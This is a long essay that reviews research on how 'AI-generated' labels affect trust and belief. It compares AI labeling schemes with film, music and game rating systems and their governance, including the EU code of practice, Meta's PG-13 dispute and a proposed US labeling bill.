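In their first experiment, in 2023, Altay and Gilardi showed nearly 2,000 Americans 16 headlines, half of them true. Some versions were written by people and some by ChatGPT. The AI label lowered ratings by 2.66 percentage points, while a "False" label on false headlines lowered them by 9.33. The AI label lowered ratings of true and false headlines by about the same amount, so it didn't help participants tell them apart.

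Human-written headlines wrongly labeled as AI-generated also lost credibility, so the label itself caused the distrust. Without labels, people rated ChatGPT's headlines 0.23 points more accurate than human-written ones, and the label lowered accuracy ratings by 0.21 points.

Later studies mostly confirm the distrust. In *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025) had 3,861 British adults read an article about universal basic income on a mock BBC page. Half of them saw a statement at the end that ChatGPT had generated the article, and they rated it 0.16 points less accurate on a five-point scale than the other half did, about 4% of the range. Their sample is probably the most representative, because it was drawn at random from the population instead of from volunteers on a survey site. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated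 Media Online* reports two experiments with 11,044 people, in which labels on AI images lowered belief in political news posts even when the posts were true.

A few studies had different results. *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (2026), by Li and Yang, found no significant effect of an AI label on either AI-written or human-written text. The Debrief's *New Research Finds AI Labels Can Backfire, Making Misinformation Seem More Credible* describes an experiment in which the label made misinformation more believable and correct scientific information less so. A label with that effect would be worse than no label, but most of the other studies found that true and false content lost credibility alike, or that false content lost more.

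The distrust is better established than its cause. Wang and colleagues gave half of their readers a short text about generative AI before the article, and the label lowered trust less in that group. The published averages imply a loss of roughly a quarter of a point among people who hadn't read the text and less than a tenth of a point among those who had. Some of the distrust may therefore come from unfamiliarity, which should fade as AI becomes ordinary. Altay and Gilardi's explanation could also be right, since people who know more about AI may be less likely to assume that it did everything.

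**Process labels and harm labels.** Pictures are a harder test for labels than headlines are, because people treat photographs as evidence. Wittenberg and colleagues showed each of 7,579 Americans one social media post with a misleading AI image that had really circulated. Some posts had a process label such as "AI-Generated", and others had a harm label such as "False". Participants did an unrelated task before saying whether they believed the post.

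| Label | Change in belief, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| "AI-Generated" | −0.14 |
| "False" | −0.23 |
| "Manipulated" | −0.27 |
| AI-generated and could mislead people (second experiment) | −0.34 |

A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers spread. A drop of 0.14 standard deviations would move a person from the middle of a group of 100 to about 44th from the bottom, and a drop of 0.34 to about 37th. Every label worked, but the plain AI label had the smallest effect. It also barely changed whether people said they would share the post, whereas "False" and "Manipulated" made them less likely to say they would.

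Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan (2026), in *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, found no such ranking among 877 German Instagram users. "AI-generated" lowered the perceived authenticity of AI images by 0.27 standard deviations, and "Misleading" by 0.28. However, the text under the "Misleading" label also stated that AI had generated the media, so the two groups saw fairly similar warnings. The German test took place in April 2025, more than a year after the American ones, and "AI-generated" had about twice the effect it had in those tests. The countries and posts also differed, but these results show no sign that people were getting used to the label.

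These results support part of the argument for harm labels. Audiences treat a process label as a mild warning, even on true posts, rather than as a neutral fact about production. A label that names the danger works as well against false posts, and sometimes better.

### Labels and persuasion

A label can make a text seem less accurate without making it less persuasive. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, Gallegos and colleagues gave 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about a public policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some people were told that an expert AI model had written it, some that a human policy expert had, and some were told nothing about the author. The messages moved people's views by 9.74 percentage points on average, and the labels did not significantly change that effect. Of the people who saw a label, 92% believed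 it, so inattention can't explain the result.

Wang and colleagues similarly found that their label lowered the article's perceived accuracy and slightly lowered interest in universal basic income, but didn't change support for the policy.

This seems reasonable for a policy argument, which readers can judge regardless of who wrote it. A faked video is different because it persuades only by seeming to show something that happened. Yet Clark and Lewandowsky titled their 2026 study *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, and Rijsbosch and colleagues cite it among research that questions how well labels work.

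People may well remember a warning label. *Deepfake Labels Restore Reality, Especially for Those Who Dislike the Speaker* (2024) reports that labels on videos often helped people remember which information was real and which came from a deepfake. Those labels showed whether the information was accurate, which an AI label doesn't do. Even a voter who remembers that a video of a politician was fake could still like the politician a little less because of it.

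A label on an election deepfake may not undo the damage, even if everybody notices and believes it. Age ratings avoid this problem because parents see them before the film starts and can keep a child from seeing frightening scenes.

### Belief in unlabeled posts

The implied authenticity effect, in which labels on some posts raise trust in the rest, takes a viewer through several steps:

1. She sees AI labels on some posts and learns that the platform labels AI content.
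2. She sees a post without a label and assumes that the platform would have labeled it if AI had made it.
3. She concludes that the picture is a real photograph.
4. She concludes that the caption is true.

Step 2 fails whenever the platform misses a fake. Even if the platform detected all AI content, step 4 would still fail whenever somebody put a false caption on a genuine photograph.

Pawelczyk and colleagues tested the first three steps. Their participants rated twelve Instagram-style posts, six of them with AI images. In the groups that saw labels, only three of the six AI images were labeled. People who had seen labels rated the unlabeled images 0.019 higher on an authenticity scale from 0 to 1, an increase about a fifth the size of the drop for labeled images. The 11,044-person study also found that labeling only some of the AI images made unlabeled content seem more authentic.

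In the German study, trust rose most clearly for genuine photographs, by 0.024. It rose by 0.011 for unlabeled AI images, which could be chance, and the study was too small to settle whether the two increases differ. The rise for genuine photographs is better news than skeptics might expect, since more trust in real photographs brings people closer to the truth.

Höltervennhoff and colleagues tested the last step with 1,354 people from the United States and the EU. Each person judged 24 posts that paired true or false claims with AI-generated or human-made images. One group saw no labels, one saw a correct label on every AI image, and one saw labels that were wrong on a third of the posts.

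| Post | How labels affected people's judgement of the claim |
|---|---|
| False claim, AI image | More often right (84.9% with a label, 82.1% without) |
| True claim, AI image | Less often right |
| False claim, human-made image | Less often right |
| True claim, human-made image | No detectable change |

People treated the label as a judgment of whether the claim was true. This helped them with false posts made with AI, but misled them about true posts made with AI and false posts made without it. Overall, people who saw labels were slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones, scoring 0.41 against 0.47 for those who saw none, where 0 is guessing. For someone with no leaning toward belief or doubt, that is about 58 right answers in 100 instead of 59.

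A loss of one point in a hundred is tiny, but supporters of labels were hoping for a gain. Better detection software wouldn't have prevented the loss, because people judged the human-made images about equally well whether the labels were all correct or a third of them were wrong. Posts like the Duterte video, which added chanting to a real crowd, benefit from this.

Headlines seem to be different. Altay and Gilardi found no significant gain in credibility for unlabeled headlines in either of their experiments. An unlabeled photograph looks more like proof than an unlabeled headline does.

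**Whether partial labeling does more good than harm.** The German figures allow a rough calculation. Suppose a platform labels a share *c* of its deepfakes. Belief in those falls by 0.091 on the scale from 0 to 1, and belief in the rest rises by 0.019. The average change in belief is

−0.091*c* + 0.019(1 − *c*)

which is zero when *c* is 0.019 / 0.110, or about 17%. Below that level, labels make deepfakes slightly more believable on average.

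| Share of deepfakes with a label | Average change in belief in deepfakes |
|---|---|
| 16.5% (AI misinformation, October 2025) | About 0 |
| 33% (deepfakes on sensitive subjects, August 2026) | −0.017 |
| 61% (test uploads, September 2026) | −0.048 |

By this estimate, the labels on AI misinformation in four European countries in October 2025 did about as much harm as good, while those in the August 2026 audit did slightly more good than harm. The estimate assumes that the effect on unlabeled posts is the same at every level of coverage. That effect is probably weaker where labels are rare, because fewer people notice them, and stronger where people rely on them. The estimate also leaves out false captions on real photographs, which would count against labels. Using the smaller figure for unlabeled AI images, 0.011, lowers the break-even point to about 11%.

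Telling people that some fakes will slip through may not stop them from trusting unlabeled content more. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) notes that the same effect, when it comes from fact-check warnings, persists even after researchers explain the labeling policy. Marking genuine content looks more promising. Pawelczyk and colleagues describe research by Pennycook and colleagues in which a "Verified" label on checked headlines kept unmarked ones from gaining extra trust. YouTube already shows "Captured with a camera" in a video's description when provenance data support it. But such marks are easier to get with a new phone than an old one, so genuine footage from poorer places might come to look suspicious.

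Ratings show the same habit in a weaker form, as when buyers take a game's descriptors for a complete list.

Surveys of parents also show a gap between how people feel about labels and what labels do for them. In the Höltervennhoff experiment, 75.7% of the people who had seen labels wanted them on real platforms, and 58% thought the labels had influenced their answers. They relied on the labels despite suspecting that they were incomplete. Among people whose labels were all correct, 67.3% believed they had noticed unlabeled AI images.

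### The price of an honest label

AI labels can also hurt the maker. In *Made with AI*, Carney, Riveros and Tully (2026) studied TikTok after it introduced its AI disclosure policy, ran eight experiments, and found that disclosure reduced engagement. The TikTok data covered 1,135,817 posts from 8,650 accounts, according to Science Says' *"Made with AI" gets lower engagement*. Sherlock Communications' *How Are Audiences Reacting To AI Content Labels?* reports a 7% to 8% loss in likes.

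Carney and colleagues ruled out quality concerns and a general dislike of AI as the cause. Followers form a one-sided emotional bond with a creator they watch often, and an AI label weakens that bond, partly because the creator seems to have made less effort. Seeger and colleagues' results fit this explanation, since the AI labels hurt emotional content most.

It also helps explain why some researchers found no loss of engagement. Wittenberg and colleagues asked people what they would do with a post from a stranger, and Gamage and colleagues, who also found no effect on engagement, were testing label designs. People with no bond to an account have less interest in it to lose. If that is right, labels mainly hurt creators who have fans, and an anonymous page that posts fake war footage would lose little by labeling it, apart from the ability to deceive viewers.

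The drawbacks of disclosure extend beyond social media. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) summarizes 13 experiments with more than 3,000 people, in which disclosing AI use lowered trust whether or not people had already suspected it. LeeYouk, who attributes these experiments to Schilke and Reimann, adds that trust fell whether disclosure was voluntary or compulsory.

Creators expect this. One creator LeeYouk interviewed makes images for a finance magazine on Instagram and uses AI to extend pictures to fit the layout. The creator hadn't disclosed this, thinking the edits too minor, and feared that viewers who saw an AI label would assume AI had made the whole post and scroll past. Altay and Gilardi measured the first of these reactions, the assumption that AI had made everything.

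For an uploader who cares only about likes, honesty is a bad bargain. Say a label costs *L*, and the platform finds and labels undeclared AI content with probability *q*. Declaring costs *L* every time. Keeping quiet costs *qL* on average, which is always less. To make honesty pay, the platform has to add a penalty *S* for the people it catches, and that penalty must be greater than

*L*(1 − *q*) / *q*

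In 2025, TikTok's own labels reached under 1.4% of AI content, so the penalty for not declaring would have had to be about 70 times the cost of the label to make declaring worthwhile. In September 2026, TikTok labelled 59% of test uploads, and at that rate a penalty of 0.7 times the cost would be enough. If uploaders strip the metadata from their files and the detection rate, *q*, falls to 20%, the penalty has to be four times the cost. Better detection therefore makes honest declaration more attractive even if the platform never announces a fine.

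Films with violence warnings sometimes earn more, and age labels can attract older children. AI labels have no comparable appeal, so record companies and creators have a reason to avoid them that film studios often lack.

A milder grade makes it easier for people who used a little AI to be honest about it. The creator with the extended backgrounds might accept "AI-enhanced" but would never accept "AI-generated". A milder grade also tempts people who used a lot of AI to choose it over the accurate one.

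In research by Carney and colleagues, disclosures that signaled more effort by the creator reduced the drop in engagement. For a song, a label such as "Written and sung by the artist, AI strings" would signal that effort without misleading anyone.

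## Who controls the ratings and who writes the AI labels

Makers who label their own work have good reason to choose the milder grade, so a lot depends on who defines the grades and who checks them. Skeptics expect the industry to capture whoever does this. Outsiders seldom see capture happen, but they can look for four signs of it:

1. Who pays for the rating body?
2. Who appoints the people who grade?
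3. Who hears appeals, and who may bring one?
4. Whose works get the milder grade when the content is the same?

The answers about money, appointments and appeals show whether an industry could steer the grades. Only the grades themselves can show whether it does.

### How the US film board is set up

The film industry funds the US film ratings board and chooses its chair. Distributors pay fees that rise with a film's budget and the distributor's income. Under the Motion Picture Association's *Classification and Rating Rules* (2020), the head of the studios' association appoints the chair, with the agreement of the head of the theater owners' association, and the chair chooses the raters. However, the rules keep the studios out of individual rating decisions.

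Industry people do decide appeals. Each studio in the association may name three members of the appeals board, as may each of up to eight theater companies. With the association's seven current members, a full board would have 64 people. Studios and theater owners would hold 47 seats, independent film companies and their trade body 9, and people from outside the industry at most 8. A hearing needs only nine members, so it can go ahead without any outsiders. Members must stay out of any case in which their own company has an interest.

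Only a film's producer or distributor can appeal its rating, and only to ask for a milder one, so appeals can correct a rating that is too strict but not one that is too lenient. A parent who thinks a PG-13 film deserved an R can write to the board but can't get a hearing.

Few ratings change on appeal. According to *G Is for Golden* (2018), a history published by the studios' association, then called the MPAA, the ratings board rated 563 films in 2017. Distributors appealed five of the ratings and won one appeal. The appeals board can't have loosened the ratings much by itself, but raters may hesitate to give an R that they expect a studio to appeal.

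### Whose films get the milder rating

The best evidence on the grades themselves comes from *The Ratings Game* (Waguespack and Sorenson, 2011), which compared films that had the same amount of sex, violence and swearing but different distributors. It measured content with scores from Kids-in-Mind, one of the two websites used in the Harvard study of ratings creep. Films from the association's member studios got milder ratings than films from independent distributors, and so did films with well-connected producers and directors.

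Yale Alumni Magazine's *PG or not PG?* reports that, among the 2,404 films in the study, a big-studio film on the border between PG-13 and R was 26% less likely to get an R than a similar independent film. If the board gave an R to 50 of 100 independent films on that border, it would give one to about 37 of 100 similar studio films. The gap may be wider for milder films. In the Robert H. Smith School of Business' *New Research Finds Bias in Hollywood’s Parental Guidance Ratings for Movies* (2010), Sorenson said that a film with a moderate score of 12 "might be twice as likely" to get an R if an independent company distributed it.

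Studios have a lot to gain from a lower rating. PG and PG-13 films in the sample earned 76% more at the box office than R-rated ones, although some of that difference must come from bigger budgets and broader stories.

Sorenson's favorite example is weaker than his statistics. He contrasts *Lost in Translation*, which got an R, with *Must Love Dogs*, a Warner Brothers comedy that got a PG-13 and that he considers equally risqué. But Focus Features, which released *Lost in Translation*, belonged to Universal, which is also a member of the association. *Lost in Translation* also has a scene in a strip club.

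The study gives stronger evidence that ratings are biased than that studios have captured the board. Sorenson suggested that raters may be star-struck or feel pressure to please famous people. Directors with a history of R-rated films also got stricter ratings than their new films' content would predict. Studio influence can't easily explain that, since some of those directors are very powerful, so raters seem to go partly by reputation. Studios may also be better at trimming a film to fit a rating. Joan Graves, who ran the board for many years, said that filmmakers commonly sign contracts promising to deliver a certain rating. A studio that removes a few frames at a time until the board grants a PG-13 may end up with a film whose Kids-in-Mind score has hardly changed.

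Piepenburg (2018), in the law review article *Not Yet Rated*, describes a working paper by the economists Lampe and McRae. They found that the board was stricter with member studios' films overall, but more lenient with those that appealed strongly to teenagers, which benefit most from a PG-13. They also estimated that adopting Britain's stricter standards in the United States would reduce film revenue by 1.7% and audiences' exposure to violence by nearly as much.

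There is also some direct testimony about studio pressure on the board. In 1975 Arthur Krim, the head of United Artists, fought the board over the R rating of *Rollerball*, because the studio expected to lose about $5 million without a PG. Richard Heffner, then the board's chairman, would have given the film an X himself, but it was released with an R. Heffner left the board in the 1990s, disillusioned with self-regulation.

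### The board's secrecy

Kirby Dick's documentary *This Film Is Not Yet Rated* (2006) drew public attention to the board's anonymity. The association had never named its ordinary raters, so Dick hired a private investigator to identify them. He found that some raters didn't have school-age children, as the association's rule required. He also compared scenes from different films to argue that the board was harsher on sex than on violence, on gay sex than on straight sex, and on independent films than on studio films.

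Graves defended the secrecy as a way to protect raters from lobbying by filmmakers and campaigners. This is reasonable, but Dick pointed out that judges and school board members also make contested decisions under their own names. If the public knows who decides, it can look for improper influence.

Graves relied on the appeals to answer the charge of bias against independents. Adweek's *Breaking News* reports her figures for the previous year, which show more than 900 ratings and eight appeals, of which two succeeded, one for a studio and one for an independent. These figures can't settle the matter, because an independent director who thinks his R is unfair may recut the film or accept the rating instead of appealing.

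In January 2007, just before the documentary came out on DVD, the association decided to name its three senior raters, and it let filmmakers cite similar scenes in other films when they appealed. A longtime member of the board also became a liaison to filmmakers, according to the Associated Press' *MPAA to Become More Accessible to Filmmakers* (2007). Dan Glickman, Jack Valenti's successor as head of the association, admitted the documentary had shown that the association hadn't explained the system well enough, according to CinemaBlend's *Documentary Forces MPAA To Make Changes*.

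In *Rated R for ridiculous*, a Los Angeles Times article, Dick called the changes "almost entirely cosmetic". Most of the secrecy did remain, since the 2020 rules still keep the other raters' names and all the ballots confidential and exclude the press from appeals. But letting filmmakers compare scenes was a real improvement, because a director can hardly prove that the board is inconsistent if he may discuss only his own film.

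The board's secrecy doesn't prove capture, but it makes capture harder to rule out. Waguespack and Sorenson could still test the board without its help, because anyone could watch and score the finished films.

### Ratings instead of laws

The film industry's main defense of its rating system is that legal regulation would have been worse. In 1969 Valenti would ask critics whether they had "a plan better than ours outside the bludgeon of the law".

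The American film industry had good reason to fear government censorship. Chicago's police began approving films in 1907, and by 1926 seven states and more than a hundred cities had created censorship boards. New York's board once cut a scene of a chimpanzee getting its diaper changed. The Supreme Court allowed film censorship in 1915 because it considered films a business. It gave films free-speech protection in 1952, and in 1965 it required censors to justify a ban quickly in court. Most censorship laws did not meet that requirement. Maryland kept the last state board until 1981, and Dallas kept the last city board until 1993.

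The old censorship was therefore already in decline when Hollywood introduced ratings, and the industry worried more about what might replace it. In the spring of 1968 the Court struck down a Dallas ordinance that let a board classify films as unsuitable for young people, but only because the standards were too vague. It accepted that governments could restrict what children see. Piepenburg reports that Valenti expected as many as forty local boards to start classifying films, while senators discussed a national system. The association's ratings began that November.

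Music, games and television followed a similar pattern:

| Medium | What lawmakers did | What the industry set up |
|---|---|---|
| Film, 1968 | Cities prepared to classify films by age, and senators discussed a federal system | A graded scale and a board |
| Music, 1985 | A Senate committee held a hearing on lyrics but had no bill | One warning, at the company's discretion |
| Games, 1993–94 | Senators held hearings and introduced a bill for a federal rating commission | A graded scale, trained raters and fines |
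| Television, 1996–97 | Congress gave the industry a year before a government committee would write ratings | A graded scale, with content letters later |

The music industry, which faced the weakest threat, produced the weakest label. The campaigners had asked for separate marks for sex, violence, drugs and the occult, but they got one general warning. At the 1985 hearing, the musician Frank Zappa accused the record companies of accepting labels because they wanted Congress to impose a levy on blank cassettes to make up for home taping.

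The 1993 hearings were about games such as *Mortal Kombat* and *Night Trap*. The bill that followed would have created a commission to supervise ratings if the industry didn't produce a credible system of its own. The ESRB opened in 1994. These four cases fit well with the idea that stronger threats produce stronger ratings, but they can't prove it.

The television industry added content letters to its ratings in a deal with advocacy groups. In return, the groups dropped their opposition to the ratings and agreed to support the system before the FCC as the only one needed to satisfy the law. The deal gave parents better information and protected broadcasters from a competing system.

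Political pressure also influenced studios after the ratings were in place. In 2000 the FTC reported that studios had marketed 80% of the violent R-rated films it studied to children under 17. President Bill Clinton and Vice President Al Gore threatened to support legislation, and the studios then promised to restrict such marketing.

In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court treated the industry's ratings as a reason to strike down a California law banning the sale of violent games to minors. The Court held that games are protected speech, so the state needed a very strong reason to restrict them and had to show that milder measures would not work. Parents could already use ESRB ratings to see what was in a game, and shops mostly refused to sell M-rated games to children. The majority thought the remaining gap in parents' control was too small to justify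 a law.

Justice Samuel Alito agreed with the result but thought enforcement might decline, because the industry had adopted ratings out of fear of regulation and the Court had just removed much of that fear. Enforcement had not declined a year later, when the FTC last sent shoppers to try to buy M-rated games and they succeeded as rarely as before. Nobody has run the same test since 2012, so Alito may still turn out to be right.

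The games industry's rating system has more force than many laws would. Publishers sign legally enforceable statements that the material they send is accurate. The ESRB can fine a publisher up to $1 million and order a recall for serious concealment. The First Amendment limits what a government can do to a game maker, but it doesn't stop a private body from enforcing a contract. The ESRB is also more independent of its founders than the film board is, because the trade group that created it can't review its ratings.

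Private control also limits free speech. The ACLU's *Filmmakers and Free Speech Groups Host "This Film Is Not Yet Rated"* notes that theaters generally won't show unrated or NC-17 films, so filmmakers who want an audience have little choice but to accept the ratings system. They also have fewer rights against a private board than against a state censor. Miramax sued the association in 1990 over the X rating of Pedro Almodóvar's Spanish film *Tie Me Up! Tie Me Down!* and lost. The judge, Charles Ramos, nevertheless called the ratings a form of censorship and accused the industry of creating "an illusion of concern for children". Later that year the association replaced the X with NC-17.

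### Britain and the Netherlands

The film boards in Britain and the Netherlands also depend on the industry for money, but the industry has less control over objections.

| | Who pays | Who grades | Who hears objections | Can a viewer challenge a mild rating? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US film board | Distributors | Parents chosen by the chair | Mostly studio and theater executives | No right to a hearing |
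| BBFC | Distributors | The board's own examiners | The board, then local councils | Yes, through the local council |
| Kijkwijzer | The industry and the government | Employees of broadcasters and distributors | An independent committee | Yes |

Two BBFC examiners usually watch a film, and a manager confirms their recommendation. A distributor who objects can ask the board to reconsider or go to the local council that licenses the cinema. Members of the public can also go to the council, which is elected and gains nothing from a film's success.

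The Dutch system gives companies more power over the grading but less over the criteria and whether to take part. Academics designed the questionnaire, so a broadcaster can't change what counts as realistic violence. Dutch law makes it hard for a broadcaster to leave, because only members of a recognized rating scheme may show programs that could harm children under 16.

The British board's independence depends partly on state power, which American courts would be unlikely to accept. British filmmakers are better protected from rival studios than American ones, but they face a greater risk of censorship. The BBFC can demand cuts, and it can refuse a certificate, which in practice bans a film from sale on disc.

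Nobody seems to have repeated the Waguespack and Sorenson test on either board, so the case for the boards rests on how they are set up. Still, any AI labeling scheme could let the public challenge a grade as too mild, as both boards do.

### Record companies and AI music firms

The record industry's AI labels do badly on every measure that outsiders can check. Record companies wrote the definitions, each company grades its own recordings, and the scheme has no appeals. Nobody can test whether some companies give themselves milder grades, because a finished song doesn't show how it was made.

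The record companies also have a stake in how the AI labels affect others. When the industry announced the labels in July 2026, major record companies were still suing Suno, a service that generates songs from prompts, accusing it of infringing copyright by training its AI on their recordings without permission. Warner Music had settled with Suno in November 2025 in return for a licensing deal, so the companies' interests aren't entirely opposed to Suno's. But AI songs compete with their artists for listeners and royalties.

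The film studios designed a rating scale for their own films, so critics worried that it would be too lenient. The record companies, by contrast, designed AI labels that will mostly put the harsher grade on other people's music. Nearly everything a Suno customer makes from a prompt is labeled "AI-Generated", while a record company can use AI for backing parts or songwriting and get the milder label or none. One would therefore expect the definitions to be strict about Suno's products and lenient about the industry's own uses of AI, as the July definitions are.

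The definitions could also fit what listeners want, because fans may well care more about who is singing than about who wrote the tune. It isn't possible to tell from the definitions alone which motive counted for more. It is more worrying that the grade can now keep competitors out of the Australian charts, because the association that decides which tracks qualify represents record companies.

Hypebot's *New AI Labeling Standard for Music Draws Support — and Hesitation* (2026) reports responses from Suno and the Digital Media Association, which represents Spotify, Apple and other streaming companies. Suno said it supported transparency and pointed to its work on watermarks and audio fingerprinting. It argued that artists, rights holders, distributors and streaming services should decide together how to show AI use to listeners, rather than leaving the decision to AI developers alone. The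 association said it had long wanted accurate data from the people who make and deliver music. Its president, Graham Davies, told the Wall Street Journal that the data has to travel "the entire path from creator to fan", as Music Business Worldwide reported.

All the parties favored labels, but each had a reason to leave the work to others. The record companies wanted streaming services to display the labels, while the streaming services wanted record companies to supply better data. Suno was willing to mark its files but saw the label itself as a shared decision.

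The record industry announced its AI labels before any major streaming service had agreed to show them. Valenti handled this better with film ratings in 1968. He spent months talking to studios, unions, religious groups and theater owners, and the theater owners became partners who had to enforce the ratings at the door. The AI labels' backers included performers and independent record companies but no organization devoted to songwriters, which may be one reason the labels don't cover who wrote the song.

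### How the grades left the European code

The European code of practice was written more openly. Its drafts were public, so outsiders could see that the first draft, of December 2025, included grades, that the second, of 5 March 2026, removed them, and that the final code of 10 June restored them as an option.

It is less clear who wanted them removed. The European Commission's *Commission publishes second draft of Code of Practice on Marking and Labelling* (2026) credits comments from hundreds of participants, including companies, academics and civil society groups, and from national governments and members of the European Parliament, but doesn't attribute the removal to any of them.

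The circumstances suggest that companies pushed for the change. The Commission described the new draft as simpler and more flexible for companies that sign, with a lower compliance burden, which are things companies usually ask for. Publishers may also have feared that the word "generated" would weaken their copyright. The Dutch researchers who praised the grades at the time were academics with no commercial interest in them.

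But there were also legitimate reasons to drop the grades. The experts had struggled to define them, and trained coders later found partial AI use hard to judge. A consumer group could easily have preferred a single label that everybody understands. The Commission could show who wanted the grades dropped by publishing a summary of the comments by type of participant.

According to Jones Day's *European Commission Publishes Final Code of Practice* (2026), companies that sign the code can rely on it to show that they comply with Article 50 if the Commission and the AI Board, a body of national representatives, find it adequate. Companies that don't sign must convince national regulators that their own methods are good enough. A company can therefore satisfy regulators with a single label and has no legal reason to use the grades. It also has a commercial reason to avoid admitting that a work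 is fully AI-generated.

### The fight over "PG-13"

The film industry has defended its labels against a technology company. On 14 October 2025 Meta announced that PG-13 ratings would guide what teenagers see by default on Instagram, because it wanted a term parents already knew. In a survey Meta commissioned, 90% of 1,000 American parents said the comparison to PG-13 made it easier to understand what their teenager would see.

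Meta had tried to adapt the film rules to Instagram. *How Instagram's 'PG-13' branding for teens unraveled* (Jacobs and Holtermann, 2026) describes how Meta's staff handled the rule that a PG-13 film can usually contain one use of the harshest swear word. A film lasts two hours but an Instagram video may last five seconds, so a limit of one use per video would allow hundreds in an evening. Meta decided to leave up videos containing the word but not recommend them to teenagers. It did the same with risky stunts, which parents mind less when Tom Cruise performs them than when a neighborhood boy does.

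Meta hadn't consulted the Motion Picture Association, which owns the PG-13 trademark. Two weeks later, the association sent a letter demanding that Meta stop using the term. The association's central objection was that parents watch whole films and discuss them, while Meta's restrictions "appear to rely heavily on artificial intelligence" (Ortutay, 2025, *Meta hit with cease-and-desist letter over use of ‘PG-13 ratings’*). Its lawyer warned that if parents were unhappy with Meta's software, they would start to doubt film ratings too.

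The two sides settled on 31 March 2026 after mediation. According to the Motion Picture Association's *Meta Agrees to MPA’s Limits on “PG-13” References for Instagram Teen Accounts* (2026), Meta agreed to use "PG-13" much less and to add a disclaimer that the association does not rate or endorse anything on Instagram.

The settlement didn't change what teenagers see. Meta said its content policies would stay the same and that it had only taken advice on how to talk about them. The association was protecting its own reputation and had no power over Instagram's content. But the settlement helped parents, who are now less likely to think that a panel of parents has checked their child's feed.

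The dispute also shows how PG-13 has kept whatever fixed meaning it has. The association's rules forbid people to rate their own work, and a trademark lets it sue those who do. Makers and uploaders, by contrast, are supposed to apply AI labels themselves. Nobody owns the letters "AI", so a company can design its own "AI" badge and decide what it means.

In its statement on the settlement, the association stressed that it doesn't rate posts by ordinary users. People who want film-style ratings for AI content should take this seriously, because the organization with the most experience running such ratings says its method applies to professionally produced films.

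### A Senate bill with a single label

The *AI Labeling Act of 2026*, a bill introduced by US Senators Brian Schatz, John Curtis and Mark Warner, would replace voluntary schemes with one compulsory label for images, video and audio. The label has no grades. Content needs it only if AI created or substantially modified that content in a way that changes its meaning, and if a reasonable person would believe that AI had not generated it.

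This test combines elements of process labels and harm labels. The notice tells people that AI was used, but only content that might fool them needs one. A speech by President Biden with a profanity inserted would need a notice even though AI supplied only one word, but an obviously unreal cartoon would not. The real crowd with false chanting would still not need a notice unless somebody had used AI to add the sound.

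The bill gives most of the work to AI companies, which would have to put a visible label and a machine-readable one in each file. Platforms with at least 10 million monthly American users, or more than $1.5 billion in yearly revenue, would have to show the label and could not remove it when content moves elsewhere. That would address the loss of metadata that makes so many current labels disappear. These platforms would also have to try to counter the "liar's dividend", the advantage people gain by dismissing genuine footage as AI.

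The bill seems to show fewer signs of capture than the record industry's scheme. The FTC would enforce the labeling duties, and courts could award damages against people who fake or remove labels. A working group under the government's standards institute would write the technical standards. Its members would include AI developers and platforms, as well as academics, privacy advocates, news organizations and people harmed by AI content. The AI industry could still gain influence through the standards, because the FTC could declare that any company following a particular standard complies with the law.

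Interested parties also support the bill. *Bill would require clear labels on AI-made content*, from the Office of Senator John Curtis, lists 15 endorsing organizations, including unions, consumer groups and three songwriters' and composers' associations, but no AI company or platform. The performers' union SAG-AFTRA backs both this bill and the record industry's labels. Performers compete with AI too, so they may want a prominent label for their own benefit as well as the public's.

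The head of the Authors Guild praised the bill on the grounds that readers deserve to know whether a human wrote what they are reading. But the bill would not require a label on an AI-written novel, because it covers only images, video and audio. For text, it only asks the working group to make recommendations.

Courts may also limit such a law. California's game law required a large "18" on violent games, and in 2009 a federal appeals court rejected both that label and the law's sales ban. It reasoned that the label forced companies to print the state's opinion, which is harder to justify than making them state a fact. A notice that AI made a video states a fact, at least when the video's origin is known, but a compulsory grade for how misleading the video is would look much more like an opinion. An American harm label may therefore have to remain voluntary.
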